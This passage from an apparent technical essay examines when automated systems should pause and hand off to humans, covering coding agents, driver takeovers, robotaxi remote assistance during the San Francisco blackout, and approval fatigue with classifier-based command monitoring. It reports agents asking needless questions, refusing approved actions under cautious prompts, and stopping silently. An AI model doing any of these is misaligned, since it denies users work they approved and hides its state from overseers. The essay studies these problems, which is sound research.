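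Pausing is by far the worst choice, although a simple gate would pause. It is better than finishing only if the answer arrives within five minutes, because five minutes of lost orders cost as much as the expected repair. Uncertainty still matters for choosing between finishing and undoing. If the chance of wrong dates were above 20%, restoring the old table would be cheaper than finishing, ignoring the cost of trying again later.

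The agent can avoid the dilemma by reordering its steps. It builds the new table next to the old one, checks it, and then swaps their names in a single transaction, which the database completes fully or not at all. It deletes the old table a week later. When the question about dates comes up during copying, the shop is still running on the old table, so the agent can wait until Monday for an answer.

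The driving planner by Pek and colleagues lets a car enter the next stretch of road only after checking that the car has a safe way out. Similarly, before each step, an agent should know that it could still finish or undo the work without anyone's help. A minimal-risk condition for an agent is any point in the task where it knows this and waiting would do little harm. A good plan has many such points.

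### What a safe pause needs

An agent should take reversible steps first, because they determine where it can stop. It can rename a table instead of deleting it, which may not be reversible, draft an email before sending it, and hold a new flight before cancelling the old one. It should leave irreversible steps until as late as possible and resolve its doubts before taking them. Even when a step can be fully reversed, its consequences may remain. If an agent gives the wrong Alice access to a building, withdrawing it on Tuesday doesn't change what she did there on Monday.

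The agent also needs checkpoints, which are saved records of what it has finished. Without them, whoever resumes the task may repeat a step. For example, the agent might pay an invoice and stop before recording the payment. A second agent would then see the invoice listed as unpaid and pay it again. The first agent can prevent this by recording a unique payment number before it pays, if the bank rejects any second payment with the same number.

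A paused agent may still be holding things that other people need, such as a locked database table, a reserved seat or a rented server. If it locks the orders table on Friday evening and then asks a question, nobody can change an order until someone replies. Each hold therefore needs a time limit. Once the lock expires, the orders can change, so the agent has to compare the table with its saved version before it continues. An approval can also go out of date, for example if a user agrees to a £90 flight on Friday and the price has risen to £240 by Monday.

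Finally, the agent has to leave a message that lets someone else take over. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a handover to explain what the agent tried, which condition it could not meet and what the human has to decide. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, adds the next action and any rules that still apply. For the migration, a useful message might read: "The shop is running normally on the old table. I have copied 1.2 million of 2 million orders. Dates such as 03/04 are ambiguous. Does the day come first? Once I know, I will continue from order 1,200,001." In about one in six AgentAbstain runs, the agent stopped silently, without giving the user any of this information.

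### The case against frequent fallback

An agent that keeps stopping may be slower than doing the work by hand, and it can look safe while being useless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian included 24 scenarios in which the user had already approved the action, so the agent should have gone ahead. GPT-4o went ahead in 79% of them by default, but in only 4% (one scenario) after a short instruction to avoid guessing and to make sure that the user wanted to proceed. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 29% to 8%.

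With the external checks in place, the figures rose to 92% and 79%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take this as evidence that safety and usefulness need not conflict. However, the prompt in that condition also contained a new sentence telling the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That sentence alone might account for much of the recovery, and the experiment didn't test it separately. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini became both safer and more useful with the short instruction. The effect of caution on usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model, and an operator has to measure it.

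Needless questions are a harder problem than most benchmarks suggest, because benchmarks contain so many unclear requests. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask questions, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Suppose an agent at a real company matches that rate and also asks about 10% of clear requests. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are vague, it will ask 43 useful questions and 95 needless ones. More than two thirds of its questions would annoy people unnecessarily, and people who get many of these may start approving the agent's requests without reading them.

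One approach is to ask only when the answer would change the result. *CONTRA* (2026) writes a program for each possible answer to a question, runs the programs and compares their behaviour. It keeps a question about how to handle an empty file if the programs treat the file differently, but drops one about a variable's name because the name doesn't affect what the program does. This method gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four coding agents tested. It requires the agent to run every version safely, which is easy for a small program but impossible for a bank transfer.

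Another response is to make unanswered questions less disruptive. In an example from CHAP, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling one, and the support agent asks a human which one the customer means. The agent provides a list of options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The default lets work continue, but it has to be harmless. Cancelling neither order is a safe default because a human can still correct it later. If the default were to cancel the older order, the agent would simply be acting on its original guess after a delay.

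Operators can also treat frequent fallbacks as a sign that something else needs fixing. CHAP suggests monitoring how often agents abstain, since a high rate may point to missing tools or unclear policies. If most of an agent's questions are about employees who share a name, adding an employee number to the request form would prevent those questions without making the agent less careful.

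## The people who answer: drivers, remote assistants and reviewers

A gate with a good uncertainty estimate can still fail if the driver, remote assistant or user responds too late or wrongly.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between a transition demand and the start of manual driving. It has to fit within the time budget, the time the driver has before the car reaches the hazard. If a driver needs three seconds and the alert comes two seconds before the car reaches a blocked lane, the gate was right to trigger but did so too late for the driver to take over.

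Some real cars give drivers even less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. One car alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were far shorter than the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157. With the average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds that the paper cites from earlier research, a driver would take over more than two seconds after the car had left its lane. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 60 metres in that time.

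Takeover time doesn't measure how well a driver responds. A driver who grabs the wheel 1.5 seconds after the alert, misjudges the gap to the next car and swerves into it would still have a good takeover time. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well people control the car in the first seconds of a takeover.

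One model of a driver taking over from the car includes three human limits. The simulated driver misjudges distances, especially long ones, treats objects that approach quickly as especially urgent, and steers and brakes with a delay. During a takeover, the software updates its estimates of these limits from the real driver's steering and pedal use. In a test with 41 drivers, this version predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed limits, and predicted them earlier. A car with such a model could keep its own safety system ready to correct a dangerous input, so it would not have to give up all control at once.

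Drivers also differ in how well they handle a takeover. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of collisions during takeover, working memory was the main factor in success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A time budget that suits the average driver may therefore be too short for many others.

### Failures without an alert

The driver's task is hardest in a silent failure, when the system misses a hazard and so drives on without issuing a transition demand. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers each face six such failures in a level 2 driving simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

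The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. On average, takeovers came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened, although the hazard, or a clue to it, had been in view for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something hid the hazard at first.

These results may be optimistic, because the drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand. Someone whose car has driven without trouble for months has less reason to expect one. The study had no group that received alerts, so it can't show how much an alert would have helped. It does cite earlier work in which drivers braked later after silent failures than when driving manually.

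Three quarters of the drivers also saw information projected onto the road ahead: boxes around the objects the system had detected, the planned path, or both. The boxes alone made drivers more aware of the situation, and more aware drivers were more likely to take over, but none of the displays had a significant direct effect on takeovers. Showing the planned path raised drivers' trust in the system, which was of little benefit because the test consisted of system failures. To benefit from the boxes, a driver has to notice that there is no box around the pedestrian, which is the same omission the uncertainty gate could not detect.

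### What remote assistants do

A driverless car has no driver to turn to, so it sends requests for help to remote assistants. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they handle these requests. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice, which the truck follows only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility described similar arrangements. For example, when a Motional car finds a pick-up area blocked, it stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes, and the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

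As a last resort, Tesla's remote assistants can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will be parked or charging. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

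*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, compares how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | Usual one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 (US centres), 250 (abroad) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not given |
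| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

According to the report, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length matters a great deal when someone is steering the car remotely and much less when the car has already stopped. Waymo says that an answer usually takes seconds, including the assistant's thinking time. The extra tenth of a second when the assistant is in the Philippines is small by comparison, and so is any transmission delay when the car has to wait for a free assistant.

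All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request remote help. Waymo argues that the raw number would mean little, because its cars send requests even when they could proceed confidently, and resolve most requests before anyone answers. Some requests only concern whether the inside of the car is clean. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would have left out most of these trivial cases. Without it, outsiders can't tell how often the assistants correct the software rather than confirm what it would have done.

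Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, which it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares, so the total number of requests may not have fallen.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Many cars needed an answer at once during the blackout, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's side.

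| Time | Waymo's account | SFMTA's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | First dark signals; no notable problems for the cars in the first hours | |
| 2:20 PM | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 PM | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin a series of calls to Waymo's hotline |
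| 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number | |
| 5:28 PM | | Staff ask Waymo to move a car that is holding up an ambulance |
| 5:43 PM | | A dispatcher reports a Waymo car blocking the way to a fire; ten minutes later a dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service | Staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

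Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. One car could make several such stops. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of vehicles.

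Not every stop happened at a dark traffic light. Waymo says the total includes stops for congestion, erratic human drivers and ordinary waits behind other vehicles. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining stops, less than 4%, number up to 64, which fits the at least 63 manual retrievals that SFCTA reported after a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

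Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, and the true total could be many times higher. In the published number, a three-minute wait at a quiet junction counts the same as a forty-minute stop that blocks an ambulance. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport, and one of these delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four.

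SFMTA is cautious about these figures because most of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. It also believes its records miss many incidents, since staff were too busy to write them down.

Waiting at a junction for confirmation was a cautious fallback while answers came within seconds, but it became part of the problem when answers took longer. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. Aurora says that if nobody replies, its trucks make a safe manoeuvre on their own, such as pulling off the motorway.

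### A queue with invented request rates

A small calculation shows how a well-staffed team can suddenly fall behind. Waymo keeps its request rates confidential, so the rates here are invented. The assistant and vehicle counts are Waymo's approximate worldwide figures for February 2026 and may differ from those on the night of the blackout.

Suppose each of 70 assistants answers one request a minute, so together they can answer 4,200 an hour. If each of 3,000 vehicles asks once an hour, the assistants are busy 71% of the time and there is rarely much of a wait. Then the power fails in one city. The 829 vehicles there ask six times an hour, while the other 2,171 still ask once:

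829 × 6 + 2,171 × 1 = 7,145 requests an hour

The backlog grows by 7,145 − 4,200 = 2,945 requests an hour. After one hour, a new request would have to wait 42 minutes.

That is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't usually ask another question. Suppose instead that each car asks, waits *W* hours for its answer, and only then drives on until its next question. In the outage area, cars drive for an average of ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour, between an answer and the next question. Elsewhere they drive for an hour. The wait settles where requests and answers balance:

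829 / (1/6 + *W*) + 2,171 / (1 + *W*) = 4,200

The wait would be about 0.18 hours, or 11 minutes. At any moment, just over half of the cars in the outage area would be standing still. If assistants take requests in order of arrival, cars in cities with full power would wait just as long.

Chance alone could not produce such a queue. If 3,000 cars each ask for help about once an hour for unrelated reasons, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 55, so it will almost always fall between 2,850 and 3,150 and practically never reach 4,200. A power cut overwhelms the assistants because it gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time. Similarly, if a company's staff directory goes down, every language model agent that needs it may ask a human for help within the same few minutes.

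The operator could hire more people, but handling 7,145 requests an hour would take 120 assistants, who would be busy only 42% of the time on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car in the outage area sent two requests an hour instead of six, the total would fall to 3,829 an hour, which 70 assistants could handle.

Waymo's later changes work mainly in this second way. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when these requests spike. One decision about a region can replace many separate answers about junctions, but a mistake in it would affect every car there at once.

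Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered them could matter. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A first frees neither car. Waymo has since described a form of triage for operational problems. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can offer fewer robotaxis when demand is high, which prevents some new requests but does little for cars already stuck in traffic.

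### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer from a remote assistant can be worse than a late one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on such a road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

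A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the self-driving car then passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car's estimate, decision rule and fallback had all worked, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The Markey report asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was not in the Philippines, so the long distance to that country cannot explain the error.

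The companies stress that their cars can reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, as Waymo has shown on video. But rejecting an answer is harder when the car asked because it was unsure. It would have to weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability by Bayes' rule is

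(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

A one in six chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second assistant. A second "No" would reduce the probability to 0.4%, but only if the two assistants' errors were independent. Both would see images from the same cameras, so one bad view could mislead them both. Investigators have not published how confident the car was or how its software used the answer.

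There were other cases. In December 2025, Waymo had filed a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is now reviewing whether the update was good enough. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Cars with the defect slow or stop for a bus and then pass it, which could result from a wrong human answer, a wrong estimate by the car, or both.

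### Users who approve an agent's commands

People who supervise coding agents answer yes-or-no questions too, often dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. People who get these requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

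Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Testing whether people notice the dangerous commands requires knowing which ones are dangerous.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

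Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. It blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the human reviewer to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. The reviewer in the earlier cost rule was wrong 2% of the time, but these testers misjudged 86% of the dangerous commands, so asking them gave very little protection.

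Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when a deleted database would be their own problem. But the drop from 17% to 5% happened within the same artificial setting, which supports the idea that many requests wear down attention.

Data from ordinary use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different kinds of work from those who chose auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

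Many users had also weakened the gate. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without an approval request, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. An operator who relies on human approval should therefore find out how many users still see the requests.

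People may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste, such as a preference for a different library, so the difference doesn't show that users catch 13 times as many dangers. But users who reject that many plans are at least reading them.

Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users see these requests less often than before, which may help them take the requests seriously. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that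 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How often agents stop and how often people interrupt

Anthropic has published more about its agent's requests for help than the seven driving companies have about requests from their cars. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks get harder, its questions also become more frequent than interruptions by users.

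The study lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped, based on 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
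| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Several of these reasons have little to do with a low confidence score. An agent that lacks a password can be certain that it needs one. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

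Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic suggests that they replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring, which may suit people whose attention fades after fifty approval requests. The most common reason users give for interrupting is to supply missing technical context or a correction.

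But this kind of monitoring puts the user in a similar position to a level 2 driver, who has to notice a failure without an alert. The user often has more time than the 1.1 seconds that drivers had left in the simulator. The user also has more to watch, since the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The study counts users' interruptions but not the errors they missed, so it can't show whether monitoring catches more errors than approval did.

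## Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift: evidence from driving

Drivers, remote assistants and reviewers can help only when the gate calls on them. A gate that does so at the right moments in testing may stop doing so when conditions change. Suppose engineers tune a car's perception gate by day, and the car then drives at night:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs accepted, per 100 | 90 | 85 |
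| Share of accepted inputs that are wrong | 2% | 12% |
| Errors that pass the gate, per 100 inputs | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Fallbacks, per 100 inputs | 10 | 15 |

Almost six times as many errors get through, but the gate still accepts most inputs and looks much as it did by day.

The small drop in the acceptance rate is easy to miss or misread. If inputs were independent, about 1 in 14 daytime batches of 100 would have 85 or fewer accepted by chance. Over 10,000 inputs, the operator would clearly see a drop to 85%, but couldn't tell from it how many of the accepted inputs were wrong. The rate would also fall to 85% if there were more odd-looking objects at night and the accepted inputs were still 98% right. To find out whether accuracy on accepted inputs has fallen, the operator needs night-time examples with known answers.

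Distribution shift can also make a gate trigger too often. When traffic lights went dark in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its assistants could answer. This failure is at least visible, because the cars stop.

### Confidence, thresholds and coverage

A tiny classifier shows how confidence can rise as inputs become less familiar. It measures one feature, *x*, and computes the probability that an object is a pedestrian and not a traffic cone:

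*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2*x*</sup>)

In training, cones had values near −1 and pedestrians had values near +1, where the classifier assigns a probability *p* of 88% to "pedestrian". At night, a reflection in a wet road produces a value of 5, far outside the training data. The classifier assigns this reflection a 99.995% probability of being a pedestrian, because the formula depends only on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two classes. Real networks are more complicated, but those built from the usual piecewise linear units also tend to give high-confidence predictions when an input is far enough from the training data.

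An ensemble doesn't always help. Five versions of this classifier, with the 2 in the formula replaced by values between 1.5 and 2.5, would all give the reflection a probability above 99.9%. They would disagree only if they had learned different criteria for identifying a pedestrian.

A confidence threshold can fail at night even if the detector's confidence falls in the dark as it should. Suppose a detector discards every box that scores below 30%, and half-hidden people typically score 45% by day and 25% at night. The lower scores fairly reflect the worse image, but the detector now discards people it would have kept by day.

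Conformal prediction fails in a similar way. In the earlier robot example, the new scenario's score was equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking because the scenarios were exchangeable. If the calibration scenes are from daytime, the new scene is at night, and night scenes usually score higher, exchangeability no longer holds. The new score will tend to land near the top, and the set will leave out the right option more than 20% of the time.

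Mathematicians can limit the damage if they know how different the conditions are. For a fixed threshold and a loss between 0 and 1,

expected loss at night ≤ expected loss by day + *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any single event. If *d* is 0.05, a miss rate of 20% by day can be at most 25% at night. But one possible event is "the image is dark", whose probability is close to 0 by day and close to 1 at night. That puts *d* close to 1, so the formula allows any miss rate up to 100%. The true rate may be far lower, but engineers have to measure it.

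### Experiments from 2019 to 2024

The standard early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on clean images and tested them on images corrupted by effects such as blur, noise and fog at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, and classifiers that were well calibrated on clean images were not always well calibrated on corrupted ones.

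Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides a network's raw scores by a constant that engineers fit on held-out data. It worked well on clean images but did worse than other methods when corruption was strong, since the constant stays the same regardless of image quality. Ensembles did best on most measures, which makes sense because their networks can disagree more as images get worse.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) took ensembles into planning in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each network in their ensemble scores a possible path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. In the cautious version, the planner chooses the path whose worst score is highest:

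*y*\* = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> min<sub>*k*</sub> log *q<sub>k</sub>*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the scene, *y* is a path and *q<sub>k</sub>* is network *k*. Suppose three networks score one path at −1, −1 and −6, and all three score another at −3. The first path has the better average (−2.7), but the cautious planner chooses the second because the −6 from one network means the first path is very unlike expert driving under that network.

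The method was tested in a simulator on scene types absent from training, such as roundabouts and hills. It could detect and recover from some of these shifts. When the networks disagreed too much about every path, an extended version queried an expert driver and learned from the answer. This version is hard to use at 50 km/h because the expert has to respond in time.

*Shifts* (2021), by Malinin, Band and colleagues, introduced a dataset of real distribution shifts, with 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. The task is to predict where other vehicles will be over the next five seconds. Models train on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes come from other places and include rain and snow.

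The benchmark scores a model much as an operator would judge an uncertainty gate. It ranks the model's predictions by uncertainty, replaces the most uncertain ones with the ground truth, as if a perfect assistant had answered, and measures the remaining error. It repeats this for every possible share of replaced predictions and averages the results. A model can score well because its predictions are accurate or because its uncertainty estimates are informative, so a good score alone doesn't show that a gate based on those estimates would work.

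*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether uncertainty can give early warning of a crash, using a simulated car that steers directly from camera images. Some tests changed the conditions, and others damaged the network itself. Dropout and ensembles both gave several seconds' warning in many of the cases where the car left the road, and both outperformed earlier monitors based on autoencoders and attention maps. Ensembles detected most failures without false alarms, even with few networks.

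By 2024, ensembles looked like the best general choice. But the evidence came mainly from classifying whole images, predicting paths, and steering on simple simulated roads, which are different tasks from detecting many objects in one frame.

### A threshold from clear days, used at night

The day and night example has a close counterpart in real images. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used the object detector YOLOv8x without retraining it and studied where to set the confidence threshold for keeping a bounding box. They allowed the detector to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image.

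Their method is conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. For each candidate threshold *τ*, software computes the average share of objects missed in *n* labelled images, *R*(*τ*). It then chooses the highest threshold for which

*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(*τ*) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.2

The extra term accounts for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the new image. With 128 calibration images, the average miss rate across them must be 19.4% or lower.

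A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night in BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. Taylor and colleagues then calibrated a separate threshold for each combination of weather and time of day. This brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night, too many for any planner to treat as real obstacles.

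The difference was less pronounced on DAWN, a smaller set of images taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. A separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rates between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

YOLOv8x was trained on general photographs, so a detector trained on night driving would probably produce fewer false alarms at the same miss rate. Lowering the threshold could not recover the 11% to 18% of objects that never received a matching box with even 0.1% confidence.

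Taylor and colleagues also tried fixing the price of an error instead of the miss rate. If the user accepts *λ* false alarms to avoid one miss, comparing expected costs as in the earlier cost rule gives a cut-off for *p*, the probability that a box is a real object. The detector should keep the box when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

For *λ* = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. A model fitted to 21,831 BDD100K images estimated *p*. It was almost perfectly calibrated on other BDD100K images, with an ECE of 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, however, about 17% of the boxes with estimates near 9.1% were real. The model was underconfident there, so the cut-off would have discarded some boxes worth keeping.

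Setting a separate threshold for each type of weather changed the combined penalty for misses and false alarms by only −2% to +3%. So whether one threshold is good enough depends on what the operator wants to hold constant. If the penalties for each miss and false alarm are fixed, the detector can miss more objects at night, when finding the rest would cause too many false alarms. Holding the miss rate fixed doesn't allow this, so false alarms increase.

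An earlier result suggests that missed objects are the main danger. Taylor and colleagues report that in 2023 Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false positives.

### Damaged sensor data and a new city

*Query2Uncertainty* tested two 3D detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar, on ordinary nuScenes street scenes and on shifted data. The shifted data had ten kinds of artificial damage, including snow and excess brightness, at three strengths each. A predicted box counted as correct if it matched a real object.

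The main remedy was isotonic regression, which uses undamaged calibration data to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to actual success. Another version also adjusts the confidence for how familiar each detected object is. It measures familiarity by comparing the detector's internal representation of the object with those of correctly detected training objects. The table gives the calibration error in percent.

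| Recalibration | Camera, ordinary | Camera, damaged | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One curve per class, with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Recalibrating the camera detector with one curve for all classes barely improved its calibration on damaged data. Separate curves for each class still clearly helped, although their error more than doubled for the camera and almost quadrupled for lidar. Also measuring familiarity reduced the error on damaged data by only about 3%.

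Familiarity helped more in a new city, when the camera detector was trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and then run on scenes from Singapore. Its calibration error was 10.1% without recalibration and 5.1% with a separate recalibration curve for each class. Adding familiarity lowered the error to 3.6%. Familiarity also improved the predicted margins of error for object positions. For lidar, the gap between the intended and actual coverage of those margins rose from 1.5% on ordinary data to 5.3% on damaged data, but only to 4.0% with familiarity.

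Part of this benefit requires a fair amount of computation. The more accurate familiarity score took 9 milliseconds to compute for 300 candidate objects on a powerful graphics card, while a simpler score took 0.6 milliseconds. With the simpler score, the camera's error on damaged data was 7.4%, about the same as with no familiarity score.

Lowering a detector's confidence in an unfamiliar object, such as the kangaroos that confused Volvo's system, isn't automatically safer. Suppose the detector gives a kangaroo's box 40% and the familiarity score reduces this to 25%. If the clean-up step discards boxes below 30%, better calibration removes the animal from the planner's list. The planner has to keep its distance when familiarity is low, as Peng and colleagues' planner did when entropy was high.

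The earlier ranking of methods does not fully apply to these detectors. On ordinary camera data, ensembles of six networks had a calibration error of 9.1%, slightly worse than the single uncalibrated network's 8.6%, while recalibration for each class gave 3.0%. *Query2Uncertainty* leaves ensembles out of its main comparisons on damaged data, so they could still lose less calibration under shift. But the advantage Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles of classifiers doesn't justify assuming that an ensemble will do best in a crowded street, where matching boxes between networks is difficult.

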